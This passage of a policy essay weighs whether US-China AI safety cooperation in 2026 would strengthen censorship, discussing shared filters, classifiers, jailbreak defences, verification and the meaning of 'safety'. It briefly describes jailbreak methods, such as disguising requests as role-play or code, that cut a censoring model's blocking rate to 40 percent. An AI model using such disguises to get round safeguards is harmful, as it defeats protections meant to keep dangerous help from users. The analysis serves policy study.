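The technology changed in 2026. In April Anthropic released Mythos, a model with cyberattack abilities that no earlier model had shown. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that it raised concern at high levels in both countries. On the first day of the Beijing summit, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading Chinese foreign policy think tank, cited Mythos as an example of how fast the risks were growing. Eight days after the break-in at Hugging Face ended on 13 July, Reuters reported the plan for an official dialogue,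 according to Asia Times (2026). The leaders had already agreed in May to hold talks, so the break-in can't explain that decision, but it may have helped turn a vague promise into a meeting.

Both governments also had selfish reasons to talk. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times thought Washington wanted a summit on AI because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand. Former American diplomat Jeannette Chu defended dialogue as a way to see where China was going with AI and to learn its vulnerabilities and how to exploit them, Chow reports. China Focus makes a similar but milder case, urging Washington to treat unofficial talks as a source of intelligence, not a concession. Such arguments may persuade a sceptical Congress, but they would also give Chinese engineers a good reason to say less at future meetings.

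The leaders and the new models probably explain why official talks resumed in 2026. The experts more plausibly influenced what the officials discussed, because a government that suddenly wants an agreement tends to use proposals that already exist. Even this influence is inferred from similar wording and overlapping careers. An official's account of where the incident channel came from would be much better evidence.

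Experts and officials in several settings have agreed about weapons, cyberattacks and human control without first settling their differences over censorship. This is encouraging evidence that safety can be separated from disputes over speech, but it is easy to overrate. Those disputes were easier to set aside because little depended on the outcome of the talks. Nobody at these meetings had to accept a foreign test result, withdraw a model or explain an accident, and none of the texts names a penalty.

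Which explanation is right also affects whether speech is likely to reach the official agenda. If careful preparation by experts shapes the agenda, speech will probably stay off it, since the experts have kept it off their own lists for years. If sudden events and the moods of two leaders shape it, the next event might be a chatbot that humiliates Xi or a fake video that embarrasses Trump. Either leader could then raise it with the other as an urgent matter of AI safety.

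## Could safety cooperation make censorship stronger?

Safety cooperation could make censorship somewhat stronger, depending on what governments share. A censor learns almost nothing from a warning that models can help with a certain kind of cyberattack. A method for stopping users from bypassing a model's safeguards is more useful, because people use the same techniques to get banned political answers. Critics also fear that joint statements make a censoring state's idea of safety look respectable. Chinese officials, by contrast, worry that foreigners use "safety" to hold China back.

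### The same tools work on both

The methods developers use to stop a model from helping with bombs would work just as well to stop it from discussing a banned protest. Engineers can filter bomb-making texts out of the training data, or fine-tune the model (train it further) to refuse requests for help with bombs. They can add a classifier, a separate program that reads questions and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. They can also monitor accounts and flag users who keep asking.

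In *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue that every improvement in these techniques also helps anyone who wants to control information. They cite a report that China's internet regulator asks developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 requests that a model must refuse, about half of them on political ideology or criticism of the Communist Party. The total is at least ten times the minimum in the published standard.

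In 2025 Huawei showed how easily developers can combine political censorship with harm prevention. With Zhejiang University, it retrained DeepSeek's R1 to block toxic speech, incitement to crime and "politically sensitive content". Huawei said the retrained model succeeded nearly 100 percent of the time and lost less than 1 percent of its performance, according to Reuters' *China's Huawei co-develops DeepSeek model, improves censoring*.

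Reboot's *AI alignment is censorship* goes further and calls all such control of a model's output "censorship". The term fairly describes how the control works, but it doesn't account for whom a refusal protects.

### What a censor can already download

Much of this technology is free. In October 2025 OpenAI released two classifiers that anyone can download and use to apply their own written policy (*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). A censor could write a policy on banned books as easily as a school could write one on self-harm. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a filter that lets its operator turn categories, including "political", on or off for each request.

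Alibaba gives away a similar filter. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) lists "Politically Sensitive Topics" beside violence, suicide and theft of personal data. The written definition covers only deliberate and demonstrable falsehoods that could deceive the public or cause social harm, but in practice the filter can block much more. *TWGuard* (2026) tested the filter's strict setting on text from Taiwan and examined 21 harmless prompts that it had flagged. Eighteen were about politics, and many were general discussion of public figures. A foreign company that installed this filter to stop bomb recipes could therefore also import some of China's caution about politics.

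Refusing to share basic filters with Beijing would thus achieve little. It would not do much to stop less experienced censors either, because their engineers can download the same tools. Ball and Hackemann cite reports that Vietnam, Russia, Belarus and Iran, among others, have tried to influence models or develop their own to suit the government's politics.

Users can still get around censors' filters. The success rate of Huawei's model at blocking requests fell to 40 percent when testers disguised them, for example as role-play or in code. Ball and Hackemann describe an argument that such jailbreaks are "freedom insurance" for people in repressive countries, much like software that bypasses internet blocks. But a jailbreak that lets a student read about Tiananmen may also let someone else get help with a pathogen, and any general defence against jailbreaks would stop both.

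### Locks for nuclear weapons

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which are locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Americans were safer if a rogue Soviet officer could not start a war. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a RAND commentary, treats sharing the designs as a precedent for making a rival's AI safer.

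American officials later decided against sharing the locks with Pakistan, partly because they feared that safer weapons would encourage it to keep them at higher readiness. RAND sees the same danger in AI, where better "seatbelts and brakes" could let Chinese organisations "drive faster and more dangerously". A test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks could also help someone train it to do so. RAND therefore prefers to discuss less technical subjects, such as risk management and incident reporting. It concedes that Chinese researchers will probably discover most of these techniques anyway, but thinks a lead of even a few months could matter.

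RAND is mainly concerned about China's technical progress, but one of its examples is about ideology. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. The raters can reward support for freedom and equality, or loyalty to the Communist Party.

The comparison with nuclear locks is weakest on this point. A lock on a warhead controls only the warhead, so the Americans didn't have to worry that the Soviets would use the locks for anything else. A filter blocks whatever its owner chooses, which could include political content.

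### What each kind of exchange would add

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) assesses four areas of research for four dangers of cooperation. Cooperation might speed up AI development in general, help a rival catch up, expose secrets, or give a rival a chance to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor in shared software.

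They judge cooperation to be easier on verification methods and shared protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations. Verification mostly checks claims a developer has already made, and protocols record what both sides know. Infrastructure such as a computing cluster can serve almost any purpose, while evaluations may reveal how to draw out a model's dangerous abilities.

Censorship is not one of the four dangers, and adding it changes some of the advice. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could protect their secrets by testing for false or biased content instead of cyberattacks. That makes sense for military secrets, but it would draw the two governments into their disputes over what is true. A cyberattack test is better for keeping political speech out.

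The gain to a censor also differs among the things governments might exchange.

**Risk findings** would add the least to a government's ability to censor. A report that a model can guide a beginner through part of a weapons project contains nothing about speech. A report that includes a new jailbreak is an exception, because a developer who fixes the jailbreak may also block a way to get banned political answers. But researchers already publish many jailbreaks, so a censor would gain only the newest ones, and perhaps only a little sooner. Governments could usually describe what the model did and leave out the exact prompt.

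Sharing **test methods** would strengthen censorship somewhat more. If foreign experts taught Chinese officials to test chatbots with disguised requests, the officials could use the same method to find political answers that the fixed questions in China's chatbot standard miss. Here too, they could learn much of this from published research on attacking models. Sharing test questions is less of a problem than sharing the method, because questions about pathogens don't help find dissidents.

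**Safeguard techniques** could help a censor most. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering the training data can give open models safeguards that are hard to remove. Someone who downloads a Chinese model can try to train out its political refusals, but getting answers would be much harder if the developer had also kept the relevant facts out of the training data. Ball and Hackemann point out that a model cannot supply information missing from its original training unless somebody adds it later. This research is already public, so excluding it from official talks would not stop a censor from using it. But the talks could add unpublished experience, such as which defences still work after months of attacks by real users.

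Governments can reduce the risk of strengthening censorship by sharing narrow safeguards. A classifier trained only on questions about pathogens is little help in censoring dissidents, while a general method for recognising disguised requests works on any subject. Similarly, a list of warning signs that someone is trying to grow a pathogen is narrow, but a monitoring system that connects one person's questions across several accounts could track a protest organiser just as well. Governments should not share such systems.

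**Verification methods** vary in their usefulness to censors more than the ranking suggests. A censor would learn nothing about speech from proof of how much computing power a developer used. Proof of what data the developer used would be far more useful, because Chinese companies may now be able to hide forbidden training data from the regulator. Bucknall and colleagues include checks on whether a developer trained a model on a given dataset among the methods that rivals could develop together. Research on these checks is already public, but government support could turn it into a practical inspection tool, which China's internet regulator could use to catch a company that had trained on a banned archive. Rivals who want to verify each other's promises should start with computing power.

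A safety policy can also strengthen censorship even when nobody shares a technique. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China can step back from the battle* reports that China is moving towards closing its most capable models and limiting them to approved users. To do this, it could easily adapt the review system it built to control AI-generated content. Closing a model makes it harder for criminals to remove its safeguards, but also prevents everyone else from removing its political training.

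### Whose idea of safety?

The legitimacy objection would remain even if the two sides exchanged no technology. In *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, Remler (2026) argues that China's AI governance "is not about safety in the Western sense" and exists to keep the Party in control. Remler adds that when Chinese officials promote "AI safety" abroad without defining it, the term's authoritarian meaning at home stays hidden. One piece of evidence is version 2.0 of China's AI framework, which counts "challenges to existing social order" as a safety risk.

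Alex Colville raised a similar worry about the safety pledge by Chinese companies, but a president's signature has more authority than a company's. If Trump and Xi jointly pledged to protect "AI safety", an official in a third country could quote them when ordering a company to stop its chatbot from criticising the government.

Remler's description of Chinese policy is too sweeping. Most of the 31 risks in the chatbot standard are harms to people or companies, and China has strict rules for chatbots that act as companions. But Remler is right about the undefined term, which would be just as useful to a censor even if Chinese officials were entirely sincere about weapons. Naming the harms solves this problem. For example, a joint promise to keep AI from helping anyone make biological weapons contains nothing the official in the third country could use for censorship.

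Part of the Chinese counterpart to this objection is that foreign tests might bring foreign values with them. Remler cites Chinese military commentators who argued in 2023 that Western models reflect Western political values and could subtly influence their users. This objection is reasonable against CAISI's count of Party narratives but weak against its cyberattack tests.

The other part is that safety talks might be a way to slow China down. A column in Jewish World Review says the challenge is to persuade Chinese officials that AI safety isn't "another name for holding China back". MacCarthy and Schonander expect China to see any pressure to restrict its open models as a "backdoor" attempt to make it less competitive. These are Western accounts of what Chinese officials think, but American writers have given those officials grounds for suspicion. MacCarthy and Schonander quote Chris McGuire,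 a former Biden administration official, who wants safety agreements that would probably put "some constraints on China's development of AI". McGuire also proposes modest limits on American AI, so the idea is less one-sided than it might sound in Beijing.

### Which replies meet which objections?

Supporters of cooperation have four main replies. Each meets some of the objections better than others.

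| Reply | "Shared methods help censors" | "Joint statements lend approval" | "Safety is a way to steer or slow China" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act in parallel | Partly, if few techniques change hands | Mostly | Mostly |
| Publish the criteria | No | Partly | Partly |
| Exclude political content in writing | Only by limiting what officials discuss | Mostly | Meets the fear of foreign speech rules |
| Point to the cost of not cooperating | Only as a reason to accept some risk | Only as a reason to accept some risk | No |

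*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) calls the first approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce the risks of its own AI because its own security requires it, whatever the other does. Neither would have to accept the other's definition of safety. Sheehan would also refuse to bargain, and would walk away if China offered safety measures only in exchange for looser chip controls. That would make it harder for either side to use the talks as leverage.

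Governments can act in parallel without transferring any technology. Karson Elmgren of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, quoted in *MAD problem*, points out that two governments that read the same technical papers may both respond sensibly. They could also agree on how to measure dangerous behaviour without sharing their results.

Sheehan's version includes some sharing, mainly of emerging threats and ways to detect and reduce dangerous abilities. A technique that made a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable would probably be worth giving even to an adversary. Comparing the two gains is a useful test for RAND's worry about China's technical progress, but it doesn't measure the effect on speech. A general defence against jailbreaks could pass that test easily and still make a chatbot's censorship much harder to get around. Officials should therefore also ask how well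 a technique would suppress a banned essay.

Published criteria let outsiders see whether "safety" refers to pathogens or dissent, and they let Chinese engineers check a foreign test for hidden political content. They don't keep a technique from a censor and may even help the censor. Ball and Hackemann want public benchmarks that show what information models suppress. Users could use the scores to choose a more open model, but a regulator could use them to find the models that still answer too freely. The benchmarks are still worth having, because a Chinese regulator already has thousands of its own political test questions, while most users have none.

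A written exclusion of political content would meet the legitimacy objection most directly. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls, limits on open models and Chinese access to American models out of the talks, but they do not mention speech. A promise to leave "lawful political expression" alone would be worthless, since Chinese law decides what is lawful in China. A closed list of subjects would work better, for example one limited to biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and systems that disobey their operators. Both governments could also promise not to cite the exchange to justify any other rule. The list would also have to govern the sharing of user data, because the cybercrime convention has a short list of crimes but its rules on evidence still cover political offences.

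An exclusion would also protect China, because American officials could not use the exchange to demand changes to its speech laws. But nobody could check what Chinese engineers later did with a shared technique, so the exclusion has to keep general-purpose safeguards out of the exchange from the start.

The dangers of not cooperating are a reason to accept some of these risks. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, cite an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests about bioweapons less reliably than American models. Anyone can download Kimi, so its weaknesses also endanger people outside China. Sheehan also warns that leaders who know nothing about the other side's safeguards will assume that it has none and race ahead. RAND adds that a lack of earlier contact made it harder to share nuclear locks with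 China and Pakistan, even when conditions otherwise favoured it. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, likewise want the two governments to get into the habit of talking before they need it.

Refusing to cooperate would not free anyone from censorship. China built its controls on chatbots without an official safety exchange, and its companies would still have to follow them if the talks ended. However, this argument justifies only exchanges that make a serious accident or attack less likely. It supports telling Moonshot that its Kimi model helps with a pathogen, and perhaps giving the company a classifier that blocks those answers, but not helping it make every refusal harder to get around.
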